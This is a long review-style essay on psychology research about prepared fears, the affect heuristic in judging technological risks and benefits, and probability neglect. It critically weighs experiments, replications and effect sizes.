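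In the first of three experiments, the announcement removed the fear of pointed guns. The second gave some evidence that fear of snakes and spiders survived, but it was inconclusive. (This appears to be the then unpublished experiment that Luck and Lipp counted among their six in 2016, which would leave five clear cases out of seven.) The third compared the two kinds of danger directly and gave strong evidence that the announcement reduced fear of both, with no difference between them.

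Luck and colleagues concluded that prepared fears are not "encapsulated from cognition" and that culture, not evolution, explains why snakes had seemed special. Their third experiment is good evidence for the first conclusion. The second needs more support, because people could inherit a readiness to fear snakes and still calm down on hearing that the danger is over. The fear module would then be selective without being encapsulated. The new design also cannot fully explain the disagreement with earlier studies, because the second experiment used the same design and its results tended in the opposite direction from the third's.

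### Did the volunteers believe it?

A volunteer who is told that the shocks are over may still sweat when shown the snake. They may know that they are safe and feel afraid anyway, as the module theory implies, or they may be afraid because they still half expect a shock. Only in the first case does the fear persist after the volunteer has corrected their estimate of the danger.

Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, favoured the second kind of explanation. He argued that people come to these experiments already expecting something bad to follow a snake, because they think snakes are dangerous and already fear them, and because a snake resembles the unpleasant outcome in some way. A strong expectation takes longer to disprove, so the fear lasts longer. Culture can produce these expectations, though Davey did not rule out evolved predispositions.

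Several findings support him. In his own experiments, people expected unpleasant events to follow pictures of snakes and spiders more than other pictures, even when he had told them that none would occur. Peter Lovibond and colleagues found that when people were under threat of shock, guns raised their expectation of it as much as snakes and spiders did. Dawson, Schell and Banis disguised a conditioning experiment as a memory test and asked volunteers throughout whether they expected a shock. The volunteers' skin conductance did not differ between the pictures until they had worked out which one came before the shock, and this was as true of snakes as of flowers. When the shocks stopped, the expectation and the skin response faded together.

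Hugdahl and Öhman, and later Soares and Öhman, excluded volunteers who said they doubted the announcement. But as Öhman and Mineka acknowledge, neither pair measured how strongly the remaining volunteers expected a shock. Someone can believe an experimenter and still put the chance of a shock at 5 per cent. The most famous results in this field therefore can't show that fear persisted after volunteers changed their estimate of that chance.

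Öhman and Mineka's best reply comes from pictures that people could not consciously see. In one experiment, Öhman and Soares conditioned volunteers using pictures of snakes and spiders, each shown briefly and then masked by a scrambled image. Volunteers who had to guess which animal had appeared were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance, yet their skin conductance came to differ between the animal that signalled a shock and the one that didn't. An expectation based on recognising the animal could not explain this difference.

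Another group in the same experiment rated how likely a shock was, and their ratings were slightly better than chance. Katkin, Wiens and Öhman later found that only people who were good at sensing their own heartbeat could predict the shocks this way. They seem to have felt their bodies react and concluded that a shock was coming. If so, the feeling shaped the estimate, as the module theory allows, and anyone using facts to correct the estimate would be arguing against evidence from the person's own body.

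Fear can also distort estimates made afterwards. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed people 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture, and which one came did not depend on what the picture showed. People already afraid of the animals greatly overestimated how often a shock had followed pictures of them, though they judged the other combinations fairly accurately and knew roughly how many shocks they had received in total. Some early studies found this error only for ancestral threats, but later studies found it for modern ones too.

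### How large is the effect?

Prepared fears are also supposed to fade more slowly than others during ordinary extinction, when nobody tells participants anything about the shocks. In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that had tested this by measuring skin conductance while participants viewed pictures of snakes and spiders. Only 10 of 27 tests were statistically significant. The reviewers concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suspected that journals had favoured the early successes of Öhman's group.

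Counting significant results can mislead, because small studies often miss a real effect. Del Giudice therefore reanalysed the same studies in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*. After corrections, the count of significant results was 11 of 26. One correction reclassified Hugdahl and Öhman's 1977 experiment as uninformative on this question, because they had never run the relevant statistical test, as their data violated its assumptions.

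Del Giudice then found that the significant p-values bunched near zero, as they should if the effect is real. If there were no effect and researchers had merely published results that were significant by chance, the p-values should be spread about evenly between 0 and 0.05.

The effect was small, though. On average across the studies, the type of picture accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in responses that the other factors left unexplained. Without the studies by Öhman's group, the figure fell to about 1.2%. At that size, a typical study, with 54 participants, would have had only a 27% to 54% chance of detecting the effect, depending on how closely people's responses to the danger and safe pictures were correlated. A reliable test would need 100 to 230 people. Del Giudice concluded that preparedness might be too weak to explain phobias but that it was too early to dismiss it.

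This also weakens the older evidence on instruction. Testing encapsulation means measuring whether an announcement changes a difference that is already hard to detect, which takes even more participants than detecting the difference itself. The groups in the 1970s studies were so small that both the successes and the failures could easily be due to chance.

Even if the effect is real, threat may not explain it. In *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (2025), Stussi pooled four experiments with a total of 247 people. The danger signals included snakes and angry faces, but also pleasant images of baby faces, happy faces and erotic scenes. The learned response to the pleasant images also faded more slowly than the response to neutral faces and coloured squares.

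Stussi modelled this with a simple learning rule. After each picture, a person's expectation of a shock moves part of the way towards what happened:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's expectation of a shock is 0.8 when the shocks stop. If their learning rate for shock-free pictures is 0.3, each one removes 30% of the remaining expectation, which falls to about 0.09 after six pictures. If the rate is 0.1, the expectation is still about 0.43. The best-fitting model had separate rates for learning from shocks and from their absence. The rate for learning from the absence of shocks was lower for both threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones, but the rates for learning from shocks did not differ detectably between picture types.

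Stussi proposes that people are slow to unlearn a link between harm and anything that matters to them, whether a snake or a baby. An evolutionary psychologist could fairly reply that babies and sex also mattered to our ancestors, but that would mean giving up the specific claim that evolution built a mechanism for learning about threats. The reanalysis used the data the idea came from, so an independent test would be more convincing.

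The claim that people spot ancestral threats especially fast has also been challenged. Öhman, Flykt and Esteves reported in 2001 that volunteers found a snake or spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than they found a flower or mushroom among snakes or spiders, and that adding more flowers hardly slowed them. But Jason Tipples and colleagues found that people also pick out harmless animals quickly among plants, so the advantage may belong to animals in general. When researchers have directly compared ancestral threats with modern ones such as guns, people have, if anything, reacted faster to the modern ones.

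### Instructions for anxious patients

Most of these volunteers were healthy, and people with anxiety disorders might find it harder to use reassurance. In *Timing Matters*, Annalisa Lipp (not the Ottmar Lipp of the earlier experiments), Merz and colleagues (2026) studied 120 patients and 120 healthy people over three days. The signals were blue or yellow lamplight, so the experiment concerns newly learned fears and cannot show whether patients' fear of snakes or spiders would respond to reassurance.

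On the first day, participants received a shock after five of the eight showings of one colour. The second day was an extinction session without shocks, and the third tested whether the fear returned, both before and after four unannounced shocks. Some participants were told before the extinction session that there would be no shocks that day, some were told after it that there would be none the next day, and others were told both or neither. Participants wore the shock electrodes throughout.

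| Measure | Day 2, after the first announcement | Day 3, before the surprise shocks | Day 3, after the surprise shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Lower for both colours; the gap between them closed sooner | No gap between the colours in people who had heard the second announcement | Gap depended on the room shown and on which announcements people had heard |
| Expected chance of a shock | No greater reduction | Lower in people who had heard both announcements than in those who had heard only the first | No effect of announcements |
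| Unpleasantness of the lamps | Fell more overall; gap between colours unchanged | No effect of announcements | No effect of announcements |

The announcement that there would be no shocks calmed the patients, though in the first half of the extinction session it calmed them less than the healthy participants. On the second day, patients who had heard the announcement rated a shock after the danger colour as more likely than patients who had heard nothing, even though it had lowered their arousal. A nervous flyer who accepts the statistics but stays afraid shows the opposite pattern. The announcement may have raised the patients' estimates by reminding them of the shocks.

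Timing also mattered. People who had heard only the first announcement reacted to the danger colour on the third day much as if they had heard nothing, but those who had heard the second did not. Lipp and colleagues suggest that therapists could therefore give patients corrective facts, such as that most spiders in Europe are harmless, after the patients have faced what they fear. Such facts are weaker than the laboratory announcement that no shock would come, because therapists can usually tell patients only that harm is unlikely.

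## Judging nuclear power and other technologies by how they feel

Facts about technologies also leave people to judge the danger for themselves. An engineer can tell people that a serious accident at a nuclear power station is unlikely, but cannot promise that one will never happen. The more useful people think the station is, the less dangerous they tend to judge it.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had people rate 30 technologies and activities for risk or for benefit. Items with higher risk ratings tended to have lower benefit ratings. People typically see smoking, alcohol and food additives as very risky and of little benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and low in risk.

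This is puzzling because risk and benefit are different things. The fun of rollerblading, for example, doesn't depend on the chance that a car will hit the skater. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argued that risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together across real technologies. A very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but a society is likely to ban one that is dangerous and useless.

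### Two kinds of correlation

In 1978, one group of people rated risk and another rated benefit, so the researchers could only compare average ratings across technologies. Those averages don't show whether people who rate nuclear power as riskier than others do also rate it as less beneficial. To find out, researchers have to get both ratings from the same people and calculate the correlation separately for each technology.

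The original finding also rested on few data points, because each technology counts only once, however many people rate it. Chambers (2022) published expert reviews of a plan to repeat the study in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. One reviewer, Toby Wise, calculated that with 14 items the researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.68 or stronger. Another, Katherine Fox-Glassman, did not find the inverse relation in her 2016 repetition of the study, and told Peer Community in Registered Reports that she did not know whether the original finding was real or an artefact.

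Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, found that items rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial. Across 18 items, the correlation was −0.63 when different people rated risk and benefit, and −0.69 when the same people rated both. Among the 349 people who rated both, those who thought Covid-19 vaccines were riskier also tended to think them less beneficial (−0.62), and the same was true of handguns (−0.46).

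The relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit varies in strength. In *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic in a Widespread Unlawful Activity*, a survey about illegal file-sharing, the correlations were only −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984) asked 159 people about 15 health-related items and found that even the direction of the relation depended on the item.

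### One feeling behind two answers

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic asked people to rate how they felt about activities such as using pesticides, on scales from good to bad and from nice to awful. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. The risk and benefit ratings differed more when feelings were strong in either direction than when they were close to neutral.

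Slovic's group explained this with the affect heuristic. When an interviewer mentions nuclear power, a listener might picture a mushroom cloud, a cooling tower and a lit-up city. Each picture carries some good or bad feeling, and together they leave an overall impression. Asked how risky nuclear power is, the listener could recall and weigh accident records, but it is much easier to consult the impression. If it is bad, the listener answers that the risk is high and, when asked about benefit, that the benefit is low. Both answers come from the same feeling, so they are inversely related even if the listener knows almost nothing about reactors.

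Alhakami and Slovic's data could also be explained if people were calculating but gave net figures, reporting risk minus benefit when asked about risk and benefit minus risk when asked about benefit. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to decide between these explanations. If people were relying on a feeling, giving them less time to think should strengthen the inverse relation, and telling them only about risk should change their judgement of benefit.

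### Judging in a hurry

In the time-pressure experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit to Australian society of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Of them, 28 had 5.2 seconds for each rating. A clock on the screen counted down, changing from green to red, and if time ran out the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

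| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Across all 23 items, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Within each person, across 21 items (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for each item (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Every figure is more strongly negative under time pressure, but most of the differences are small. Finucane and colleagues tested the difference in the within-person correlations and described it as approaching significance. Their p-value was 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The p-value on the more usual two-tailed test would be about 0.11.

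The correlations across people differed more. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The inverse relation was stronger under pressure for 19 of the 23 items, but the difference was significant for only five, which did not include nuclear power (−0.30 against −0.07). The 19 results are also not independent, because the same 54 students produced all of them, and a few students who answered unusually could have shifted many of the correlations at once.

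The experiment also probably did not compare feeling with deliberation. The hurried students took about 101 seconds over their risk ratings and the others about 127, or roughly four and a half seconds an item against five and a half. Five and a half seconds leaves little time to deliberate about the risks of something like chemical fertilisers. Finucane and colleagues also note that time pressure may increase arousal as well as reduce thought, so a stronger inverse relation could come from stronger feelings.

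One comparison in the paper favours their view. The unhurried Australians showed weaker inverse relations for many items than the Americans in the 1994 study, who had rated the items quickly as part of a longer experiment. But the groups also lived in different countries, where people may see these hazards differently.

Later accounts made the result sound firmer than it was. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* that the inverse relation "increased greatly under time pressure". The claim that deliberation weakens this heuristic still depends on one small experiment with a borderline result, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, studied choices between risky options, which is a different task from rating a technology.

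### Information about one thing changes the judgement of another

Finucane and colleagues' other experiment has fared better. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each one and rated all three again. Each group's texts described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low.

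The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record, close federal regulation and an accident at Three Mile Island that had harmed nobody's health. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the rating of risk or benefit, whichever the text left out, moved in the predicted direction in ten of twelve cases. Both exceptions involved low-benefit texts.

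Individual responses varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and did not change in the rest. So students tended to revise both judgements together, but many revised only one or neither.

More than twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from Britain. They registered their plans in advance and improved the statistics. The original analysis had largely counted how often ratings moved in the predicted direction, not how far, and had treated one person's answers about three technologies as if they came from three people. The new model accounted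 for differences between people and between technologies, and for everyone's initial ratings.

| Text | Predicted effect | Average change in the unmentioned attribute |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, with ratings changing by between about half a point and one point on the ten-point scale. The fourth failed because people who read that a technology had little benefit rated its benefit considerably lower but did not rate it as riskier. This is unlikely to be a fluke, since the two exceptions in the original experiment came from the same condition.

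The replication is strong evidence that information about risk changes judgements of benefit. A true statement about reactor safety can therefore make the public's estimate of the danger more accurate, but it can also lead people to rate the benefits of nuclear electricity more highly without giving them any reason to.

### Do reflective people rely less on feeling?

If deliberation weakens the affect heuristic, people who are better at deliberating, or more inclined to do it, should show a weaker inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* with 41 Swedish students, who rated the risks and benefits of 64 activities. The correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.54.

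The students also took a battery of tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Students who scored higher on this test had weaker inverse correlations, as did those who scored higher on intelligence, numeracy and arithmetic. When the researchers controlled for intelligence, only cognitive reflection remained significant, and only barely (p = 0.043). With 41 students and so many tests, that could easily be chance, and Skagerlund and colleagues ask readers to treat it with caution. Working memory, on which deliberation is supposed to depend, had no detectable relation to the heuristic.

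Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) found the opposite in a far larger study, *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, which surveyed 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccination and two uses of gene technology. People who scored high on need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys thinking, showed a marked inverse relation, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.60 for harm and benefit to humans. Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected them to show a weaker one. Among low scorers the correlations were positive, between 0.34 and 0.44, so those who thought vaccines more harmful also tended to think them more beneficial.

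Sleboda and Lagerkvist suggest that people who like thinking may use it to defend what they already believe. That could explain the high scorers' ratings, but the low scorers may have been careless. Someone who agrees with everything in a long survey will rate both harm and benefit as high, which produces a positive correlation. They will also get a low score for need for cognition, because 18 of the scale's 30 statements express a dislike of thinking. A person who ticked "agree" every time would score 84, and anyone below about 88 counted as a low scorer. The low scorers' ratings are consistent with this, since their averages for every harm and benefit, of pesticides and vaccines alike, fell between 6.4 and 7.5 on an 11-point scale.

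The high scorers were thoughtful but still showed the inverse relation, so carelessness would not explain it. They showed it even when their general attitude to a technology was neutral. This is hard to explain with the affect heuristic, because someone with no strong feeling about food additives has little feeling to consult. However, Sleboda and Lagerkvist measured attitude as a stand-in for affect, and a neutral attitude can also reflect mixed feelings. The two studies measured different things, the ability to catch one's own errors and the enjoyment of thinking, so both could be right. Neither gives good reason to believe that people who think more rely less on feeling when they judge technologies.

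### Is it really feeling?

None of the experiments on information measured how people felt after reading the texts. Efendic and colleagues emphasise that this is true of both their replication and the original. The experiments showed that risk and benefit judgements change together, but something other than affect could cause this.

Averaging people's ratings makes the inverse correlation look stronger than it is in any one person, because individual quirks cancel out, but it doesn't create the correlation. In a survey of 575 young Swedish adults by Skagerlund and colleagues, the correlation across 64 activities was −0.85 using average ratings, but typically about −0.50 within a single person. All but three of the 41 students had a significant inverse correlation of their own.

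The choice of items matters more. The students in that study gave cocaine 6.2 out of 7 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, and drinking water 1.7 for risk and 6.0 for benefit. Those answers are correct, and the students could have reached them without consulting their feelings. A list that runs from hard drugs to salad will produce an inverse relation between risk and benefit even when people judge every item accurately, whether or not that relation holds among industrial technologies. Correlations across such lists are therefore poor evidence of a bias. Experiments that change people's judgement of risk by giving them information about benefit, or the reverse, are much better evidence.

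Perhaps people like their opinions to fit together, so a person who has just called nuclear power dangerous may feel uncomfortable praising it. Skagerlund and colleagues tested a version of this by asking some of the 575 adults only about risk and others only about benefit. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, practically the same as when one group rated both, so people were not just adjusting their second answer to match their first. They might still have formed a coherent opinion long before the survey. Andreas Glöckner's model predicts this, because it holds that people use a single process to settle on the most coherent interpretation of all the cues. However, a drive for coherence should work in both directions, and a technology's uselessness did not make people think it more dangerous.

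The affect heuristic has the same difficulty with the low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to arouse much feeling. They also suggest people may know that useless technologies are seldom very risky, since nobody would tolerate a technology that was both useless and dangerous. But people who reasoned this way consistently would also infer that a dangerous technology still in use must be valuable, and the high-risk texts had the opposite effect.

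A simpler kind of reasoning fits the results rather well. The American participants rated how beneficial each technology was "to U.S. society as a whole", and it is natural to subtract the harm from accidents before answering. That would explain why information about risk changed the benefit rating. People are much less likely to subtract benefits when rating how "risky" a technology is, which would explain why information about benefit had a weaker effect on the risk rating. It is harder to explain why judged risk fell after the high-benefit texts, unless some people take "risky" to mean little more than "bad", a possibility Efendic and colleagues also raise. To rule out such interpretations, researchers could ask about quantities that don't involve subtraction, such as the number of deaths per year and the amount of electricity produced.

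The most direct test of the heuristic would be to change people's feelings without changing the facts. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues put people in a bad mood and found stronger inverse correlations between perceived risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues measured the existing moods of American participants and found a stronger inverse relation among the happier ones. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since few of the American participants were in a bad mood, but they don't give a clear account either. Judgements of risk also depend on more than liking. O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, found that people's moral views of an activity affected how risky they thought it was. Disapproval may work through feeling, but it may also work through a wish for the facts to support one's moral view.

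Affect remains a plausible part of the explanation, because Alhakami and Slovic found that how much people like a technology correlates with how risky and how beneficial they judge it to be. The experiments have not shown that affect is the cause.

### Did this heuristic evolve?

Slovic and colleagues claim that gut feeling helped our ancestors survive, for example by helping them judge whether an animal was safe to approach or water was safe to drink. The claim is reasonable for feelings in general, but they don't test it, and judging the safety of food preservatives is very different from judging whether water is foul.

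Feelings about technologies such as nuclear power must be largely learned, since our ancestors never encountered them. Finucane and colleagues' theory also implies this, because it borrows the idea of images "marked" with feeling from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who held that the marks come from a lifetime of learning. The habit of consulting the marks might have evolved, perhaps because an animal that had to decide quickly whether to eat a strange fruit only needed to know whether to approach or avoid it, and didn't need separate estimates of poison and nourishment. But a person could equally well learn the habit in childhood, by finding that quick overall impressions usually serve well enough.

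Researchers studying fear of snakes could use laboratory monkeys that had never seen one, but no comparable experiment exists for the affect heuristic. It would help to know whether young children, or people who grew up without advertising and news, judge something less useful because they dislike it. It would also help to know whether this effect is stronger for an ancient hazard such as rotten meat than for a pesticide that people dislike equally. For now, the case for an evolved affect heuristic rests on feelings being useful and fast, but learned habits can be useful and fast too.

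## Electric shocks, drug side effects and the neglect of probability

People who judge a power station have to estimate the chance of an accident themselves, and their feelings may distort the estimate. An experimenter can remove that step by stating the probability, as a doctor does when telling a patient that a drug has a 10 per cent chance of causing insomnia. The experimenter can then test whether the stated probability affects people's choices.

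### The price of avoiding a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine a 1 per cent or 99 per cent chance of either losing 20 dollars or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it.

| | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss when 20 dollars is at stake | $0.20 | $19.80 | 99 |
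| Median price to avoid losing 20 dollars | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Median price to avoid the shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Anyone who goes by expected value should pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance of a shock as to avoid a 1 per cent chance, however much they dislike shocks. The same ratio applies to losing money, but there people offered only 18 times as much, mainly because they would pay a dollar to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents. For the shock, the median offer rose by less than half, from 7 dollars to 10, although someone willing to pay 10 dollars to avoid the 99 per cent chance should pay only about 10 cents to avoid the 1 per cent chance.

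Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, already assumed that people give small probabilities too much weight and respond too little to differences in the middle of the scale. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that strong feelings exaggerate both tendencies. In their view, a shock becomes frightening as soon as it is possible, and raising its probability adds little to the fear. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) cites a 1975 experiment by Elliott that fits this idea, in which people waiting for a shock had much the same heart rate whether its probability was 50 or 100 per cent.

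The small difference between the median prices doesn't prove that anyone ignored the probability of a shock. If fear hardly depends on that probability, the prices may be more reasonable than they look. Suppose someone would pay D dollars to avoid the anxious wait and S dollars to avoid the shock itself. The medians then require D + 0.01 × S = 7 and D + 0.99 × S = 10, so D is about 7 and S is about 3. This person takes full account of the probability but minds the fear more than the pain. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats the medians as if one person had named them both.

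The result is also less secure than its fame suggests. In another experiment in the same paper, with only 40 participants, most people preferred 50 dollars to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when the chance was 1 per cent. FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the kiss experiment, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018, and none to repeat the shock experiment. It records the 2018 attempt as a failure. Among 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss at 1 per cent and 51% chose it under certainty, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. Both experiments tested the same theory, so this failure is a reason to be cautious about the shock result, although film stars may simply arouse less feeling than shocks do.

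### Sunstein's argument

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. He relied partly on the shock experiment, and also cited one on arsenic in drinking water, in which people typically offered to pay about as much to remove a vividly described cancer risk as to remove one ten times larger.

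Sunstein distinguished probability neglect from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just watched a house burn down may overestimate the number of fires, and learning the correct figure could correct that estimate. Probability neglect can persist even when people already know the correct figure. In one of his examples, an airliner crashes, many people suspect terrorism, and some travellers avoid flying even though they accept that the risk is tiny. He added that they may be avoiding the anxiety of the flight as well as the crash, much like the person who pays 7 dollars to escape the wait.

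Sunstein thought people could pay a high price for safety without neglecting probability. A person who pays 100 dollars to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 900 dollars pays far more than the expected loss of 90 cents, but may just be very cautious. If they would pay the same amount when the risk was 1 in 100,000, caution no longer explains it. Sunstein accepted that large differences in probability often matter to people, and that they consider it more carefully when neglecting it would be expensive. He cited an unpublished study in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and waiting time to reduce the risk of an air disaster. He also thought that focusing on the worst case could be sensible when nobody can assign a probability.

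Sunstein was mainly concerned with how governments respond to public fear. Frightened voters may demand protection from remote dangers, and officials may then spend heavily for little gain while neglecting larger risks that alarm nobody. He wanted institutions that make agencies consider probability, and saw early examples in American law. In 1980, for instance, the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating a toxic substance. He also observed that a government could use vivid worst cases to draw attention to risks that deserve it.

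In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein added that public fear is itself a cost, and that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. This changes the policy advice considerably. If a town's water is safe but its residents are terrified of it, a cheap filter that calms them may be worth installing. The statistics settle whether the water is dangerous, but officials would also need to know how much the residents are suffering and whether an explanation would help as much as the filter. (Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, has objected that Sunstein mistakes differences in values for errors about risk.)

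### Side effects matched with money

The shock experiment compared an electric shock with a fixed loss of 20 dollars, but some people may find the shock much worse. Pachur and colleagues set the sum separately for each participant. They asked 40 students at the University of Basel to imagine an illness and two equally effective drugs, one of which was certain to cause a particular side effect. The students stated how much extra they would pay for the drug without it. Across 12 side effects, the median amounts ranged from 10 Swiss francs for complaints such as fatigue to 50 for memory loss.

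The students then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which their own prices replaced the side effects. Pachur and colleagues give the example of a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 15% chance of fever | 10% chance of insomnia |
| Matching gamble | 15% chance of losing 20 francs | 10% chance of losing 25 francs |
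| Expected loss | 3.00 francs | 2.50 francs |

By expected value, the student should choose B in both versions. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose A in both, because fever is less bad than insomnia. Decision theorists call this second rule minimax, and it ignores the probabilities.

Students picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems, and they reversed their choice between matching drug and money problems 46% of the time. Pachur and colleagues call this difference the affect gap, because students rated every side effect as more upsetting than losing the amount of money they had assigned to it.

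A reversal rate of 46% is close to the 50% expected from random choices, so the students might just have been choosing carelessly. To check, Pachur and colleagues looked at the reversals in problems where the two rules disagreed. If the students had been careless, about half of these reversals would have gone from expected value for money to minimax for drugs, and half the other way. Instead, 86% went from expected value to minimax.

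Two further experiments produced the same gap. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for money and the second is for the side effects or hotel amenities.

| Experiment | Students | Choices with the better expected value | Students who fitted expected value best | Students who fitted an outcome-only rule best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 40 | 61%, 49% | 60%, 30% | 5%, 45% |
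| Hotel amenities | 80 | 84%, 71% | 94%, 59% | 4%, 39% |
| Side effects, with clicks recorded | 96 | 72%, 57% | 73%, 20% | 21%, 76% |

In the hotel experiment, participants chose between chances of winning things like a sea view or a massage, and the outcome-only rule was to go for the best prize however unlikely it was. The same pattern appeared with these pleasant outcomes, so it is hard to attribute to a heuristic that evolved specifically for danger. In the side-effect experiments, students rated how much each outcome, including flatulence, would upset or annoy them, so those experiments did not measure fear.

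In the third experiment, students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. For money, they opened each kind of box about 5.5 times per problem. For drugs, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times. The word "neglect" is a little too strong, because even the students who seemed to be following minimax looked at probabilities more than four times per problem, though they gave them little or no weight.

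### Are the prices right?

All of this depends on whether the prices reflect how bad people find each side effect. Suppose a student would pay 10 francs to avoid a week of fatigue and 50 francs to avoid a week of memory loss. They find memory loss twenty times as bad as fatigue, but 50 francs is all they can afford. They are then offered a choice between an 80% chance of fatigue and a 10% chance of memory loss. Their stated prices give expected losses of 8 francs for the fatigue and 5 francs for the memory loss, so they should risk the memory loss. If memory loss were priced at twenty times fatigue, its expected loss would be 20 francs, and they should risk the fatigue instead. A researcher who relied on the stated prices would see them choose fatigue and wrongly conclude that they had ignored the probabilities.

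Pachur and a colleague had earlier asked people for their prices twice and found the answers reliable. That rules out random pricing, but a student could still consistently understate how bad memory loss is. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) provide better evidence in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*. They gave 82 students 44 problems of each kind, enough to estimate each person's sensitivity to outcomes separately from their sensitivity to probabilities. The students were more sensitive to differences between side effects than to differences between amounts of money, as they should be if their prices were too close together. But they were also less sensitive to probabilities in the side-effect problems, which mispricing alone would not explain.

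McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) raised another difficulty in *Valuing Money and Things*. People can calculate 10 per cent of 25 francs but not 10 per cent of insomnia, so they might use probabilities less whenever an outcome is not a number, with or without strong feelings. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half the students their own prices beside the side effects, so that a problem read "fever (15 Sfr)". This made no detectable difference to the choices. The students could have ignored the prices, but a lack of numbers to multiply cannot explain their choices.

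Suter and colleagues also compared choices within each format. Students were less sensitive to probabilities when the outcomes were more upsetting, both for side effects and for sums of money. But the more upsetting monetary losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the size of the losses, rather than how upsetting they were, could explain the difference for money.

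The stakes in these experiments were imaginary, and people might take probabilities more seriously if they were really going to suffer. *Money does not stink* reports an experiment in which participants faced real unpleasant smells and real losses of money, matched by what each person would pay to avoid the smell. They were still less sensitive to probability for the smells than for the losses. A bad smell is a mild harm, though, so the result is little evidence about choices in which someone's life is at stake.

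### Weighing badly or not weighing at all

A person can be insensitive to probabilities without ignoring them. In prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is a distorted version of its probability. Suter and colleagues used this formula:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives. A lower γ makes people less responsive to differences in probability, and a higher δ raises all the weights. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability. For students who did not see prices beside the side effects, the average estimates were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72 for money, and γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58 for side effects. With those values, a 1% chance of losing money has a weight of 0.15 and a 99% chance has a weight of 0.94. For side effects, the weights are 0.54 and 0.96. Someone with these average values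 would treat a 1% chance of a side effect as more than half as bad as certainty, which is close to ignoring the probability.

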